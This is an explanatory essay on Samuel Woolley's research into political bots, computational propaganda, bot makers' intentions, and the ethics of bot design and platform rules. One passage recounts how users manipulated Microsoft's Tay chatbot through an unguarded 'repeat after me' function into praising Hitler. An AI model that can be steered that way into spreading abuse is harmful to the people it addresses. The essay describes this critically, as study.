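# Samuel Woolley on prosocial bots and the ethics of bot design

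## Woolley's critique of political bots and his case for good ones

Samuel Woolley is a communication scholar who studies how people use automated social media accounts, or bots, to manipulate politics. He has held a chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh since 2024. Before that, he earned his doctorate at the University of Washington, co-founded a research project on online propaganda at Oxford, directed a laboratory at the Institute for the Future (a research organisation in California), and taught at the University of Texas at Austin.

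Since 2015 Woolley has also argued, often with co-authors, that automation is not wrong in itself. A bot can help a reporter publish, an activist organise or a citizen monitor officials, so judging one requires looking at what it does and for whom. His defence of good bots holds only if their makers can automate accounts without causing the harms he identifies in his critique of political bots.

### What counts as a bot

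Woolley uses the word "bot" broadly. In *Manufacturing Consensus* (2018), Woolley's doctoral dissertation on the 2016 US presidential election, it means software that automatically does an online task a person would otherwise do by hand. This includes crawlers that collect web pages and accounts that post jokes. In *Bot for President*, a conference paper on the same election, Woolley reserves the narrower term "social bot" for bots that communicate directly with people on sites such as Twitter, Facebook and Reddit.

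Woolley uses "political bot" in two senses. In 2016, he and his doctoral adviser, Philip Howard, defined it as an algorithm that imitates real people on social media to manipulate public opinion. No political bot in this sense could be good, because manipulation is part of the definition. But Woolley's dissertation also describes private citizens who use "political bots" to spread useful information and criticise the powerful, where the term must cover any bot active in politics. In his critique, Woolley usually uses the narrow sense. Interviewees also kept asking him what he meant by "bot", and he concluded that scholars should define the bots they study by their particular function in spreading information.

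### The critique: automation, anonymity and false popularity

Woolley and Howard use the term "computational propaganda" for the larger practice of using algorithms, automation and human curation to spread misleading information on social media. Woolley regards it as an old activity on a new scale, distinguished from earlier propaganda by automation and anonymity. Automation lets a few people post as if they were many, which amplifies their own views and can bury other people's, while anonymity leaves them with little fear of discovery.

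Both features appear in the case of a man whom Woolley calls Olaf, a retired software engineer in the American Midwest. Olaf said in September 2016 that he used automated software to run several thousand political Twitter accounts. He showed Woolley several that had each tweeted hundreds of thousands of times in a short period, some of them more than a million times. Olaf wanted to be a television pundit and thought that becoming famous for his opinions on Twitter would help him become one.

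The figure of several thousand is Olaf's own, and he was an outlier. Most of the other private citizens in the study who built bots ran ten or twenty accounts, or at most one or two hundred. Olaf's accounts misled readers about how many people were speaking, because someone who saw dozens of them agree had no way of knowing that they all belonged to one man. Woolley's objection does not depend on whether the tweets were true.

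Olaf needed no party or government behind him, which is why Woolley speaks of a "democratization" of propaganda. At the time, Twitter had an open API (application programming interface), which let outside software read from and post to the platform. Free services such as If This Then That let even people who could not write code automate an account. Hobbyists with quite different aims also benefited from this openness, which matters for any proposal to shut bots out.

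Woolley calls the main effect that propagandists seek "manufacturing consensus", a term he adapted from *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's book on how mass media help to control public opinion. Herman and Chomsky were concerned with media that a small elite could control, while Woolley is concerned with the appearance of agreement among ordinary people. In his reconstruction of the 2016 campaign, bots followed a candidate and liked or retweeted the candidate's posts, which raised the public counts. The candidate then cited the counts as evidence of support that the polls had missed, and reporters repeated them. The people behind the bots hoped that voters would think the candidate was popular and join in.

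Many such accounts are designed to influence a platform's ranking software rather than to persuade people. They repeat a hashtag until the software lists it as a trend, and journalists who look to trends for stories may then pick it up. Woolley gave the example of the Parkland, Florida, school shooting in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*. Bots and human-run fake accounts promoted the claim that the student David Hogg and his fellow survivors were actors. The claim reached the top of YouTube's trending list, and several news outlets reported it.

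The evidence is better for the inflation than for its consequences. Woolley cites Kollanyi and colleagues, who counted five times as many bot messages for Donald Trump as for Hillary Clinton in the week before the 2016 vote. He also cites an analysis that judged nearly half of Trump's Twitter followers to be fake, though he notes reports of a similarly high number among Clinton's. It is much less certain who paid for the bots. Consultants hinted to Woolley that campaigns bought them through subcontractors, but could not give him convincing evidence.

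The dissertation is not quite consistent about the effects of political bots. Woolley writes that his fieldwork cannot support causal inferences, but also that the popularity that bots lent to Trump "undoubtedly had effect" throughout the campaign. Interviews with people who build bots cannot establish that. He was more careful when he told Hendrix that nobody can say whether online propaganda swung an election, and that researchers will find effects if they look at particular groups. His example was journalists and activists who leave a platform after coordinated accounts attack them. His earlier article *Automating Power* (2016) described a related form of suppression, in which bots flood news streams with spam during a crisis so that dissidents cannot use them to organise.

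### "Bring on the Bots"

Journalists were already reporting such cases when Woolley and Hwang (2015) published *Bring on the Bots* that May in *Civicist*, a publication of the civic-technology organisation Civic Hall. Tim Hwang was then a fellow at Data & Society, a research institute in New York. Woolley and Hwang did not dispute that politicians around the world were using bots to pad their follower lists and disable activists. They asked whether using bots is objectionable because of the nature of bots, or because of the means they employ and the intent behind them.

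They answered that the trouble with the "good bot" is "a failure of design, not a failure of automation", as the essay is quoted in *Samuel Woolley*, Data & Society's list of his work connected with the institute. They urged readers not to dismiss what bots might do for the public. Their claim is more modest than the title suggests. They accepted that well-meant bots had disappointed and denied only that automation was the reason, so someone might still design a better one.

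The essay asks about both means and intent, but these are separate tests, and Woolley's later fieldwork shows why neither is enough alone. He met many people who used bots to push their political opinions and believed they were helping their country. When asked about the ethics of this, one of them, an amateur builder from Illinois, replied that he had broken none of Twitter's terms of service. Good intent is easy to claim, and most of these users would pass a test based on sincerity alone.

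A bot's technique alone does not determine whether it is ethical. Woolley describes "roadblock" bots, which watch for a topic and flood it with noise. People have used them to stop activists from organising on Twitter, but a builder can also direct the noise at users who harass others. A rule against the technique would forbid both uses, while enforcing a rule based only on motives would mean trusting what builders say about their own. Anyone who accepts Woolley and Hwang's framing therefore still has to decide how much a good purpose can excuse.

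### The argument from 2015 to 2020

In 2015 Woolley was the first "provocateur-in-residence" at Data & Society. According to Gorwa (2015), in *How To Think About Bots (New York)*, he led a week-long workshop there on what bots mean for public life, with scholars, activists, artists and policy thinkers. The participants wrote a series of short essays titled "What Is the Value of a Bot?", and thirteen of them also signed a joint essay, *Botifesto* (2016), by Woolley, danah boyd and colleagues. In December 2015 the institute also released a video on how political actors use social bots to manipulate opinion, and in March 2016 Woolley and Hwang wrote in *Slate* about the likely future of automated politics.

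Woolley developed the more hopeful view of bots further in two book chapters, both listed in his *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024). In 2018, he and Samantha Shorey described the bot as a "proxy", a stand-in connected to its maker but separate from them. In 2020, he and M. Kumleben asked whether social bots could serve peace.

In his dissertation, also from 2018, Woolley explains most plainly why he thinks blaming the tool is a mistake. One interviewee, a technology worker from New York whom he calls Roger, said he could make bots that bring people together over an issue as easily as bots that divide them. Woolley agrees that bots are neither good nor evil in themselves and argues that calls to ban every bot from Twitter "miss the mark".

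He supports this by comparing propagandists' bots with those of "Pan", an educator and software engineer in Chicago. Pan built a Twitter bot that posts facts about nuclear arms and disarmament from an open database, and it had more than 50,000 followers when Woolley wrote about it. Like the propagandists, Pan had a cause, and his accounts post more than any human user could. Woolley distinguishes them from bots built to amplify or harass because they are openly bots and post established facts. They also usually work alone, whereas a propagandist's accounts support one another.

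The contrast between Pan's bot and Olaf's accounts is good evidence for the claim about automation, since both men automated their posts but only Olaf disguised how many people were speaking. It does not show that automation is harmless, because Olaf could not have run thousands of accounts by hand, and Woolley himself names automation as one of the two things that make computational propaganda more potent than its predecessors. The defensible version of his view is that automation is necessary for this kind of deception but leads to it only through the maker's further choices. He treats anonymity similarly, observing that it hides propagandists in democracies but also protects activists under repressive governments.

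Woolley considers bots neutral only as a class of software, roughly as one might call printing neutral but not a particular pamphlet. He insists in the same dissertation that builders encode their politics in their bots. Pan told him that users tend to overlook this because they see a bot as mechanical and therefore innocent.

### The book *Bots* and its reviewer

Woolley's most general treatment of the subject is *Bots* (Polity, 2022), written with Nick Monaco. The book begins with a history of the bot from the early twentieth century, then covers social, political and economic life, and ends with artificial intelligence, social theory and the future. Monaco and Woolley argue that bots deserve study as a new form of media because they increasingly mediate communication between people. They also argue that a program does not need human intelligence to have social influence.

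Their examples include both useful bots that write routine sports and financial news and harmful ones that send messages for con artists. In the political chapter, they classify manipulation techniques, including "hashtag poisoning", the overuse of a hashtag in a toxic way, and draw cases from countries including Russia, Taiwan, Mexico and Bahrain. They end the book with the moral position of the 2015 essay, calling bots "a reflection of the people who build and use them" and asking builders to put their best qualities into them.

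Ho-Chun Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College reviewed the book for the *International Journal of Communication*. Chang (2023), in *Nick Monaco and Samuel Woolley, Bots*, called it an invaluable resource and a comprehensive picture of bots as they were before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. He praised its classification of bots for showing the ethical and political concerns each kind raises, and thought its treatment of political discussion especially strong. He was less satisfied with the theory, which he found closer to a primer than an in-depth study, and complained that the examples sometimes read as a loosely connected list.

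Chang's main criticism was that Monaco and Woolley never say where a bot ends and an algorithm begins. He pointed out that bots and algorithms can both distort public opinion, and that bots are special because people see them as agents. The missing distinction matters for the defence of good bots. If a bot differs from a ranking algorithm mainly in how people perceive it, then users' beliefs about an account are central to judging it, and the openness of Pan's bots is more than a courtesy. Woolley had recorded a similar difficulty with the word "bot" in his dissertation five years earlier.

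Woolley has not changed his position since. In a 2023 interview with Democracy Paradox, *Samuel Woolley on Bots, Artificial Intelligence, and Digital Propaganda*, he said that people tend to "demonize all bots". His counterexamples were accounts that post a news organisation's headlines and a humour bot by Darius Kazemi that spliced two headlines into one.

### How much of his work concerns good bots

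These writings are a small part of Woolley's published work. His curriculum vitae lists four published books, and all but *Bots* are about propaganda and disinformation. It also lists 25 peer-reviewed journal articles up to 2024. Only one of them, on automated journalism in China and the United States, mentions the promise of automation in its title, along with its perils. Most of the others deal with manipulation, harassment, paid influencers or political talk on messaging apps.

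The dissertation has the same proportions. Woolley writes that the beneficial democratic uses of bots "are not the focus", and that his choice of a single contentious election had overshadowed them. He included Pan and Roger in a study meant to explain propaganda, not to find out how often good bots succeed. He suggested that comparing cases chosen for their democratic benefits would be a better way to study beneficial uses.

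## What interviews with bot makers showed

Woolley's view that makers' choices matter more than automation rests largely on interviews with the makers. Two easily confused works from 2018 draw on such interviews. "The Bot Proxy", a book chapter, is based on interviews with roughly 40 bot makers. The curricula vitae of Woolley and Shorey (2024) list only the two of them as its authors, while the contents list from the publisher, Routledge, adds Philip Howard. Woolley's dissertation reports more than nine months of fieldwork around the 2016 election and over 40 interviews with campaign workers, journalists and politically active citizens.

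The totals are similar, but the interviewees were not necessarily the same people. The chapter treats bot making as a form of self-expression, whatever the bot is for, while the dissertation is about an election. Some makers may appear in both, because the dissertation also uses interviews from outside the campaign. Two of its main sources on good bots, whom Woolley calls AJ and Leah, spoke to him in March 2015 and March 2017.

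During the campaign Woolley knocked on doors for Bernie Sanders in New York, made calls for Clinton in Detroit, and went twice to Trump's headquarters, where staff turned him away. He had planned to study civil-society groups alongside campaigns and journalists, but he kept meeting individuals who had built political bots on their own. One campaign volunteer told him about a friend whose bots on the dating app Tinder sent her matches reasons to vote for Sanders. He called such people "digital constituents" and made them the third group in his study. The makers he met included software developers, artists, lawyers and teachers, from their late teens to their fifties, and many of them built bots as a hobby.

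Woolley describes this qualitative work as neither reproducible nor generalizable. He studied what makers did and intended, not the effects of their bots. He also did not study people who build bots for companies or non-governmental organisations, so the evidence on good bots is incomplete, since such organisations are likely to build some of them.

Woolley could also seldom check what makers told him against what their bots did. He tried to follow the bots, but there were tens of thousands of them, often of unknown origin, and the accounts kept disappearing, so he relied more on what makers said. Many of the propagandists he interviewed over the years bragged about their work, he told Hendrix, and he had to separate their biases from what had happened. People who build bots for good causes may also describe their own work too favourably.

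### The bot as a proxy

Woolley and Shorey see a proxy as something between a mask its user wears and an independent being.

Woolley develops the same idea at length in his dissertation. The maker writes code that reflects the maker's purposes and determines what the bot can do, then launches the bot and gives up most control over it. The bot then acts for the maker, even while the maker sleeps, but input from other people and programs on the platform can change what it does. Because its behaviour comes partly from its maker's intentions and partly from this input, the bot is only semi-autonomous. Woolley concludes that makers are responsible "to a degree" for what their bots do. He does not specify the degree, and the idea of a proxy does not determine it.

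In April 2015, a man Woolley calls Harry was one of the first makers to describe to him the relationship between a maker and a bot. Harry borrowed from the philosopher Ian Bogost and called bots "independent objects that do the work of the philosopher". Woolley took him to mean that a maker builds functions into a bot and releases it into the world, where it does the maker's work but also has its own identity.

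Pan, the Chicago educator whose bot posts facts about nuclear arms, tells his students that computers are stupid and do exactly what people tell them to do. Both men can be right about the same program. A bot told to reply with phrases it has picked up from other users will follow that instruction exactly, but its maker still cannot know what it will say. A bot that posts entries from a fixed database is much more predictable. Woolley argues that even a bot that repeats one message can have unexpected effects among many other users and bots. That is true, but it is equally true of a leaflet, and the bot's own behaviour remains just as predictable.

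Woolley observes that bots communicate with one another and with the programs that rank trends. He later wrote a chapter on the subject with Wei-Jie Xiao, "Bot-to-bot Communication", for *The SAGE handbook of human-machine communication* (2023). Such communication makes responsibility harder to assign. When one bot answers another, each is acting for a different maker, and neither maker may be watching.

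### Intention and attention

The makers interviewed for "The Bot Proxy" judged their bots by intention and attention. Intention meant whether the bot achieved what its maker wanted. The aim was often practical, such as rallying volunteers, gathering petition signatures or translating for users who did not share a language. Makers with these aims often called a bot a "tool" and compared it to a paintbrush or an instrument. Attention matters because a petition bot can run without a fault and still fail if nobody sees its posts.

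In his dissertation Woolley explains how bots on Twitter got attention. A bot's posts appeared in its followers' feeds, but bots without followers had to find an audience. Some were listeners, which waited for people to mention a topic and then addressed them. Pan recommended this approach for bots that criticise politicians or policies. Makers had also used listeners to bring information to isolated users and to connect groups that might not otherwise speak to each other. Woolley also counts roadblock bots, which flood a topic with noise, as listeners.

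Other bots tagged a user repeatedly so that their messages appeared among the user's mentions and might be visible to other people. One interviewee had tracked a smear campaign in which hundreds of bots tweeted rumours about a single person. Woolley judges that the bots largely failed to pass for a crowd of real attackers because the accounts were new and had no followers. A bot maker he calls Walter concluded that a bot is effective only if its maker can verify that the message is reaching people.

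One interviewee used the term "dancing bear-ware" for bots that fell between listening and shouting. These bots drew attention, as a dancing bear does, by saying odd, almost human things. Makers had used them to argue about politics and to distract people who were posting racist remarks.

Intention and attention measure success from the maker's point of view. The smear campaign drew little attention, yet Woolley acknowledges that it was distressing, and its target would have felt that distress even if nobody else had been reading. If it had reached a large audience, its makers could have called it a success by both measures. The interviews therefore show what makers hoped for, but judging whether a bot is good also requires considering the people it affects.

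### Tay

The best-known case of a bot behaving in ways its maker did not intend is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) recounts that Microsoft gave Tay the personality of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and designed it to learn from the people it talked to. A Microsoft researcher said it was meant to entertain. Users soon steered the conversation to race and politics and goaded the bot into praising Hitler and repeating conspiracy theories. Tay sent more than 93,000 tweets before Microsoft shut it down after one day. Woolley adds that trolls had found a simple "repeat after me" function, which Microsoft had left without safeguards.

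Tay's case includes every step of the proxy idea. Microsoft wrote and released the bot, Tay spoke for a company project, and strangers changed what it said. Tay got plenty of attention but behaved very differently from how its makers had intended.

Neff and Nagy asked who or what was acting when Tay tweeted. They studied what Twitter users said to and about the bot rather than its inner workings. They began with "proxy agency", the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the way people get others to act for them, either because they lack the means or because they think others would do better. Bandura was describing human helpers. Neff and Nagy argue that with a bot like Tay, influence runs in several directions. Designers give the bot its abilities, users respond to it as if it had a personality, and their responses affect what it can do next. They call this "symbiotic agency", a capacity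 to act that the people and the technology produce together.

A comparison in their article between Tay and XiaoIce supports the point about inputs. Microsoft had based Tay on the technology of XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese platforms, who turned to it for jokes and for comfort after a breakup or job loss. Related software thus fared very differently with different users. The comparison is loose, however, because the bots also differed in language, persona and platform.

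Symbiotic agency explains how Tay's tweets came about better than it explains who is responsible for them. The users who fed Tay abuse acted deliberately, but they could do so only because Microsoft had let strangers' words shape the bot's replies on a public platform. People who help cause an outcome are not all equally responsible for it, and a maker who designs a bot to learn from strangers has chosen to risk their teaching it abuse. Neff and Nagy agree with Woolley that the maker's intention only partly explains what a bot does, but their support is not wholly independent, because Neff sat on his doctoral committee and both thanked him for suggestions and edits to their article.

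### Bots in the newsroom

Journalists gave Woolley his most detailed examples of useful bots. AJ, a reporter who had built several for Twitter, called them "information radiators". Woolley defines an information radiator as a social bot that a journalist uses to report more effectively, or even continuously. AJ received far more information than he could turn into stories, including records of how members of Congress had voted. A bot could publish such material while he worked on something else.

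One of AJ's bots followed the gun control debate by reposting politicians' tweets whenever they mentioned guns. He built it with an assault weapons ban and a bill on background checks in mind. AJ published the code and described a broader version that could collect tweets on any subject. He told Woolley that his bots held elected officials accountable. The bots did put officials' statements in one place, but his word alone doesn't show that any official behaved differently as a result.

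Leah, a journalist and designer at a major American news publication, described a bot that failed in a public trial. Her team built it while experimenting with bots for messaging apps such as Facebook Messenger, WhatsApp and Slack. Readers could use it to send questions and tips to reporters and to get headlines, polls and the candidates' positions. Many found this range of functions confusing and the bot's messages annoying, sometimes like spam. Leah thought afterwards that readers should have been able to choose to receive only poll updates, for example.

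Leah came to believe that her bot should have done just one thing, as AJ's gun-control bot did. Her case is the clearest example in the interviews of what Woolley and Hwang had called a failure of design. Her team had an honest purpose and the automation worked as intended, but the bot offered too much at once. This is a single case, however, and the explanation comes from the bot's designer.

Newsroom bots in 2016, like Pan's, were labelled as bots and ran individually. According to Woolley, the bots used against journalists tended to pose as ordinary users or news sites and mostly ran in large networks. One such network threatened Jewish journalists under the hashtag #thelist. A researcher who had spoken to several of these journalists told Woolley that many stopped reporting on the far right for a time.

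Readers can use the two marks together to learn who is speaking and how many speakers there are, both of which manufacturing consensus conceals. The marks need a small qualification as a description of 2016, because Woolley writes in one place that news organisations clearly marked their bots and in another that the bots "often" identified themselves. They are also an incomplete test of a good bot, since Tay was a single account that Microsoft openly presented as a chatbot, and it still published abuse.

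The marks do not make a newsroom bot neutral either. Woolley concedes that journalists who program a bot decide what it will share, and so help to set the public agenda. He draws on the theory that news media influence what people think about more than what they think. AJ's bot reposted politicians' own words, but AJ chose guns as the subject. Some of the politically active citizens in the study went further and regarded journalists' use of bots as a form of computational propaganda.

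Pan observed that users see a bot as mechanical and therefore innocent, which complicates the case for labels. A reader who learns that an account is automated may trust it more, assuming that a machine has no opinions. To judge AJ's bot, a reader would need to know that AJ made it and what he programmed it to select.

Woolley was less cautious in *Bots aren't just service tools—they're a whole new form of media*, an essay for the news site Quartz soon after the 2016 election. He imagined bots that would moderate online disputes and supply information "without bias", but he also wrote that a person always stands behind a bot. If so, somebody must choose the moderator's sources and decide which claims it corrects. The concession in the dissertation is more convincing.

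### The developer who said he was not a bot

During the 2016 campaign, Woolley and his Oxford colleagues published work identifying highly automated Twitter accounts that amplified partisan views. An American developer behind one of these accounts wrote to object that he was a person who used software to automate his presence on Twitter, not a bot. His account tweeted almost every second and had sent hundreds of thousands of messages, mostly for one political side. But it also carried original posts, and he regarded it as an expression of his own views.

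Woolley replies in the dissertation that the developer, though not a bot himself, was using one by Woolley's broad definition of the word. The software was generating the tweets, but it existed only as an extension of its maker.

The exchange shows that calling a bot a "proxy" settles little about whether it is ethical. The developer defended his account by saying that it spoke for him, which is what makes it a proxy. AJ could say the same of his gun-control bot, and Olaf could say it of each of his several thousand accounts. Woolley applies the term to social bots in general and to political bots in particular, so it describes both good and bad bots. The term is useful because it rules out two excuses. A maker cannot disown a bot as an independent machine or treat everything it posts as if a person had written it.

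The ethics of the developer's bot account depend partly on what it led other people to believe. If it was his only account, it did not exaggerate how many people shared his opinion. Its rapid posting could still mislead readers into thinking a tireless enthusiast was posting by hand, unless the profile disclosed the software. Even readers who knew about the software might object to the number of posts.

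The interviews suggest that makers differ in how they think about their bots. Journalists mostly told Woolley about usefulness and saw their bots as tools. Campaign workers and digital constituents were quicker to treat bots as persons, and much more likely to think of them as fake profiles that imitate people. This fits the contrast between labelled newsroom bots and disguised political ones. However, a maker's view of a bot doesn't reliably show which kind it is, since the makers in "The Bot Proxy" also spoke of tools, and a propagandist may see a thousand false accounts the same way.

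Woolley has not always ruled out disguised bots either. In the Quartz essay, he listed "virtual confederates", which pretend to be real people during social science experiments, among the promising uses of bots. His example was Kevin Munger of New York University, who used fake Twitter accounts to ask people to stop posting racist language. Munger ran the accounts by hand, but Woolley thought bots could do the same work. Such bots would lack the label he found on newsroom bots, and the people they addressed would believe another user had rebuked them.

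## The duties of bot makers and platforms

If a bot is its maker's proxy, the maker is partly responsible for what it does, but this leaves open what the maker should do about it. Woolley and twelve co-authors addressed that question in *Botifesto*, first published as "How to Think About Bots" on the technology site Motherboard on 23 February 2016. They considered bots from the standpoints of designers, people who use bots for civic purposes, and regulators. Shorey and Hwang were among the co-authors, but the essay has no credits for individual parts, so its views can only be attributed to the group.

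### Semi-autonomy and blame

Woolley and his colleagues start from the idea that bots are semi-autonomous, meaning that their behavior depends on both their makers' intentions and their inputs. They give the example of automated customer-service lines, where callers get angry when the system fails to recognize what they say, then take it out on the person who finally picks up. They think such blame is often misplaced, because makers do not always intend the bad result and some deliberately build bots whose actions they cannot foresee. This complicates responsibility, in their view, but they still want to hold people responsible for design choices.

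They test this on the Random Darknet Shopper, an artwork by the Swiss collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik. The artists gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to spend at random on Agora, an online black market, and exhibited what arrived. One purchase was $48 worth of ecstasy. According to Vice, the other twelve were legal, but Swiss police seized everything, and for three months the artists expected a charge of drug possession. Splinter's *Robots are starting to break the law* quotes one of them, Domagoj Smoljo, as saying, "We are responsible for everything the bot does, as we executed the code."

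Ryan Calo, a law professor, had already imagined such a case. In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he pointed out that criminal law commonly requires intent. Someone who programs a bot to surprise her with random purchases does not intend to buy contraband, so its illegal purchases might be "crimes without perpetrators". He was less lenient about the actual artwork. He told Splinter that he presumed the artists wanted contraband for their show, and that leaving the bot in a black market until it found some was hard to distinguish from intent. On this reasoning, a maker who leaves each purchase to chance is still responsible for where the bot shops.

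No court tested that reasoning. The group writes that the prosecutor dropped the charges, though Vice reports that there had never been any. The prosecutor considered possessing the ecstasy a reasonable way to start a public debate about the questions the exhibition raised. This justification excuses the artists because their work had public value, and it would have applied equally if they had bought the pills themselves. The outcome therefore does not support the idea that semi-autonomy reduces a maker's blame.

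The group's other case is a bot owned by Jeffry van der Goot, a developer in Amsterdam. It recombined random pieces of his tweets into new sentences. In 2015 it produced one that sounded like a death threat and mentioned an upcoming event in the city, and the police came to question him. Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* adds that van der Goot's bot was replying to another bot, and that he deleted his own at the police's request. He had not created the bot. Its creator, who lived in France, apologised to him and reported feeling scared.

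Woolley later used the incident in his dissertation as an example of a proxy that did something its creator had not intended, but he named van der Goot as the builder. This mistake hides why the case is difficult. The programmer in France wrote the code, van der Goot supplied the words, another bot supplied the prompt, and nobody composed the threat. Digital Journal quoted van der Goot as saying that he was apparently responsible because the bot used his name and his words. A better reason is that he was running it and could shut it down. Even when several people contribute to what a bot says, usually only one of them controls whether it keeps posting.

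### What makers owe

The group concludes that makers should examine the values underlying their bots and state them explicitly. They defend messiness and experimentation, but do not think either excuses releasing bots indiscriminately. Journalists have a further duty because their work depends on verification. A bot that receives inaccurate data will eventually publish errors, and could libel someone. Woolley and colleagues ask whether makers are prepared for the consequences and how they would stop a bot's misinformation from spreading. They do not answer these questions, or explain how a bot should issue a correction or how closely its maker should monitor it.

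Alexis Lloyd, one of the signers, extended the designer's duty in *Our friends, the bots?*, a companion essay from Data & Society. She asked designers to think about the kinds of relationships their systems establish with people, as well as how the systems function.

A statement of values would not restrain a propagandist who is proud of his cause. It may also do little for readers unless it names someone responsible for the bot. Pan, who built the bot about nuclear arms, told Woolley that if he tweeted the same facts by hand, people would expect quick replies to their questions and hold him accountable. People find it harder to attribute intentions to a bot. Naming a maker whom readers can contact would restore some of the accountability that automation removes.

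The group warns against "manipulative anonymity" and says makers must consider deception, but it does not spell out a duty to tell users that an account is automated. Woolley gave openness more weight in his dissertation, and by 2024 he was asking for laws on the subject.

### Two tests for regulators

The group suggests that regulators start with the behaviour people want to prevent, and offers two values as guides. The first is "decisional privacy", the philosopher Beate Rössler's term for people's ability to make and act on their own decisions without unwanted interference. Applied to bots, it means that automated accounts should not unduly influence how people vote or what medical treatment they receive. The second is democratic discourse, which needs a diversity of voices. A bot has some claim to protection under the First Amendment to the US constitution because it is a form of speech.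 It also acts on someone's behalf, and may amplify that person's voice or drown out other people's.

Woolley and colleagues admit that decisional privacy conflicts with bots that act as "speed-bumps", nudging people toward behaviour that benefits society. A bot that encourages a healthier way of life, for instance, would be trying to influence medical decisions, which the test is supposed to prevent. They ask how a policy could allow such bots while stopping manipulative ones, but do not answer.

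The same difficulty arises outside health. AJ wanted his bot to hold politicians accountable for what they said about guns, and voters are among the people who do that. A rule against influencing votes would therefore forbid his bot as well as Olaf's accounts. The test is usable only if "unduly" refers to the means of influence, such as falsehood or a hidden source. An openly automated account that reminds people to get vaccinated would then pass, while a thousand invented patients who recommend a treatment would fail, even if the treatment worked.

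Democratic discourse is a better guide to the harms in Woolley's critique because it covers accounts that fake a crowd or bury a conversation, whether or not their posts are true. It helps less with a roadblock bot aimed at harassers, which also drowns out speech but may let the harassers' targets speak more freely.

### Platforms and open access

In 2016 platforms were mostly responsible for overseeing bots. The group observed that companies like Twitter and Facebook could not catch every bot and did not want to. The group asked for action against automated abuse, coercion and deceit, but opposed removing all bots because that would also eliminate those that do useful journalism or make people laugh. Platforms therefore needed a policy they could administer that distinguished between uses.

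Woolley found in his interviews that a platform's technical design already did some of this sorting, though crudely. Twitter had an open API, and its users were used to hearing from strangers. Facebook kept its API far more closed and changed it often, and its users mostly dealt with friends and family. A maker he calls Mayer could run several thousand accounts on Twitter but was lucky to keep fifteen going on Facebook.

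Both Pan and Mayer benefited from Twitter's openness. Woolley writes that the company may have meant it to encourage innovation, but that coders came to use it to spread computational propaganda. Facebook's restrictions reduced the problem but did not end it. Some makers got around the API by having software operate the site through a browser, as a person would. Two said that when Facebook caught their fake profiles, it pushed them to create automated pages instead of simply deleting the bots. Woolley suspected that bots could spread the most misinformation on Facebook through pages, because people talk to strangers on them.

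By 2020 Twitter was asking bot makers to explain their bots in advance. *Hello, Twitter Bot!* (2022), an article in the journal *Catalyst* by Line Henriksen and Cancan Wang, two researchers in Scandinavia, describes how they had to tell the company what their bot was for and which functions it needed. The bot, Hello30762308, replied "hello" to people who used the hashtag #hello. To stay within Twitter's rules on automation, it answered only five to ten matching tweets every fifteen minutes. Twitter still shut it down for spamming, and it later came back without its makers knowing why. It posted its last greeting on 23 September 2020, after 1,749 tweets, when Twitter again judged it to be spam and withdrew its permission to post.

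This is a single bot, and unsolicited greetings from a stranger can reasonably count as spam. But its makers had declared an honest purpose and limited its activity, and they still could not tell what would keep it online. Such vetting also does little for the people a bot talks to. The makers had disclosed the automation more clearly to the company than to the public, and one of them worried that a Japanese singer who had replied warmly to the bot might not know what it was. Its profile text, "Hello, I hear your #hello", did not identify it as a bot.

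Price soon became a barrier too. In February 2023 Twitter (later renamed X), which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn, announced that it would end free access to its API. The free plan it introduced in March let a program post up to 1,500 times a month but not read other people's posts, and the cheapest plan that included reading cost $100 a month. Many hobbyists closed their bots or moved them to other sites. A bot like Pan's, which takes its facts from an outside database, could continue on the free plan if it posted no more than about fifty times a day. AJ's gun-control bot would have needed a paid plan because it had to read politicians' tweets before reposting them.

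A fee screens bot makers by their ability to pay, which is a poor indicator of what their bots do. A well-funded campaign can pay it more easily than a teacher who makes bots as a hobby. X also did not pair the fee with reliable labels. Woolley and Trauthig (2024) noted in *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* that changes to X's authentication system let accounts that concealed their automation carry the blue checkmark.

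### From voluntary ethics to regulation

Between the 2016 essay and that article, Woolley tried to influence designers directly. In 2018 the Institute for the Future, where he then worked, and the investment firm Omidyar Network launched a toolkit called the Ethical Operating System, or Ethical OS. His curriculum vitae credits it to him and the game designer Jane McGonigal. Pardes (2018), in *Silicon Valley Writes a Playbook to Help Avert Ethical Disasters*, described it as meant to connect researchers who study technology's effects on society with the companies responsible for those effects.

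The toolkit contains fourteen scenarios about the long-term effects of technology, a checklist of eight areas of risk and seven strategies for acting on what a team finds. The risks that Coyote Communications (2018) lists from it include disinformation, users' implicit trust and "hateful and criminal actors". The last would have been useful for Tay's makers to consider. Woolley said in Omidyar Network's launch announcement that good intentions must include safeguards to keep others from corrupting a maker's ideas. The 2016 group had warned generally about careless release, and Woolley's statement adds a duty to anticipate misuse.

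Nearly twenty companies, schools and start-ups, including Mozilla, were trying the toolkit at its launch. It later reached other professions. *Constructing the Future of Social Work Tech Habits of Mind* (Bibbs, Wolfe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), for example, applied it to social work. People probably found the exercise worthwhile, but its uptake is not evidence that any product became safer. The toolkit also depends on a team that wants to avoid harm, so it offers little protection against Olaf, or a company that finds a risk and decides to accept it.

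Woolley made a broader version of the argument in his book *The Reality Game* (2020). In a Texas Observer interview about the book, *The Internet Broke Democracy. To Fix It, Design for Human Rights*, he said that Facebook and Twitter had not been designed with democracy and human rights in mind, and he compared their efforts to fix this to rebuilding a plane in flight. He said the founders of the big platforms had assumed that open communication would serve democracy, without considering how to promote equity and human rights. He wanted computer scientists to learn to design for democracy from the start, and gave Ethical OS as an example. The example makes the principle sound more concrete than it is, because human rights include both free expression and protection from abuse, and a designer still has to choose between them when a bot brings them into conflict.

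By then Woolley was already looking beyond bot design. The book excerpt in The Economist's *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back* calls for laws that more clearly bar social media firms from selling ads that target minorities with politically charged falsehoods. In the accompanying interview, he welcomed bots that expose malicious bots, provided their makers build in safeguards to stop others from using them for harm.

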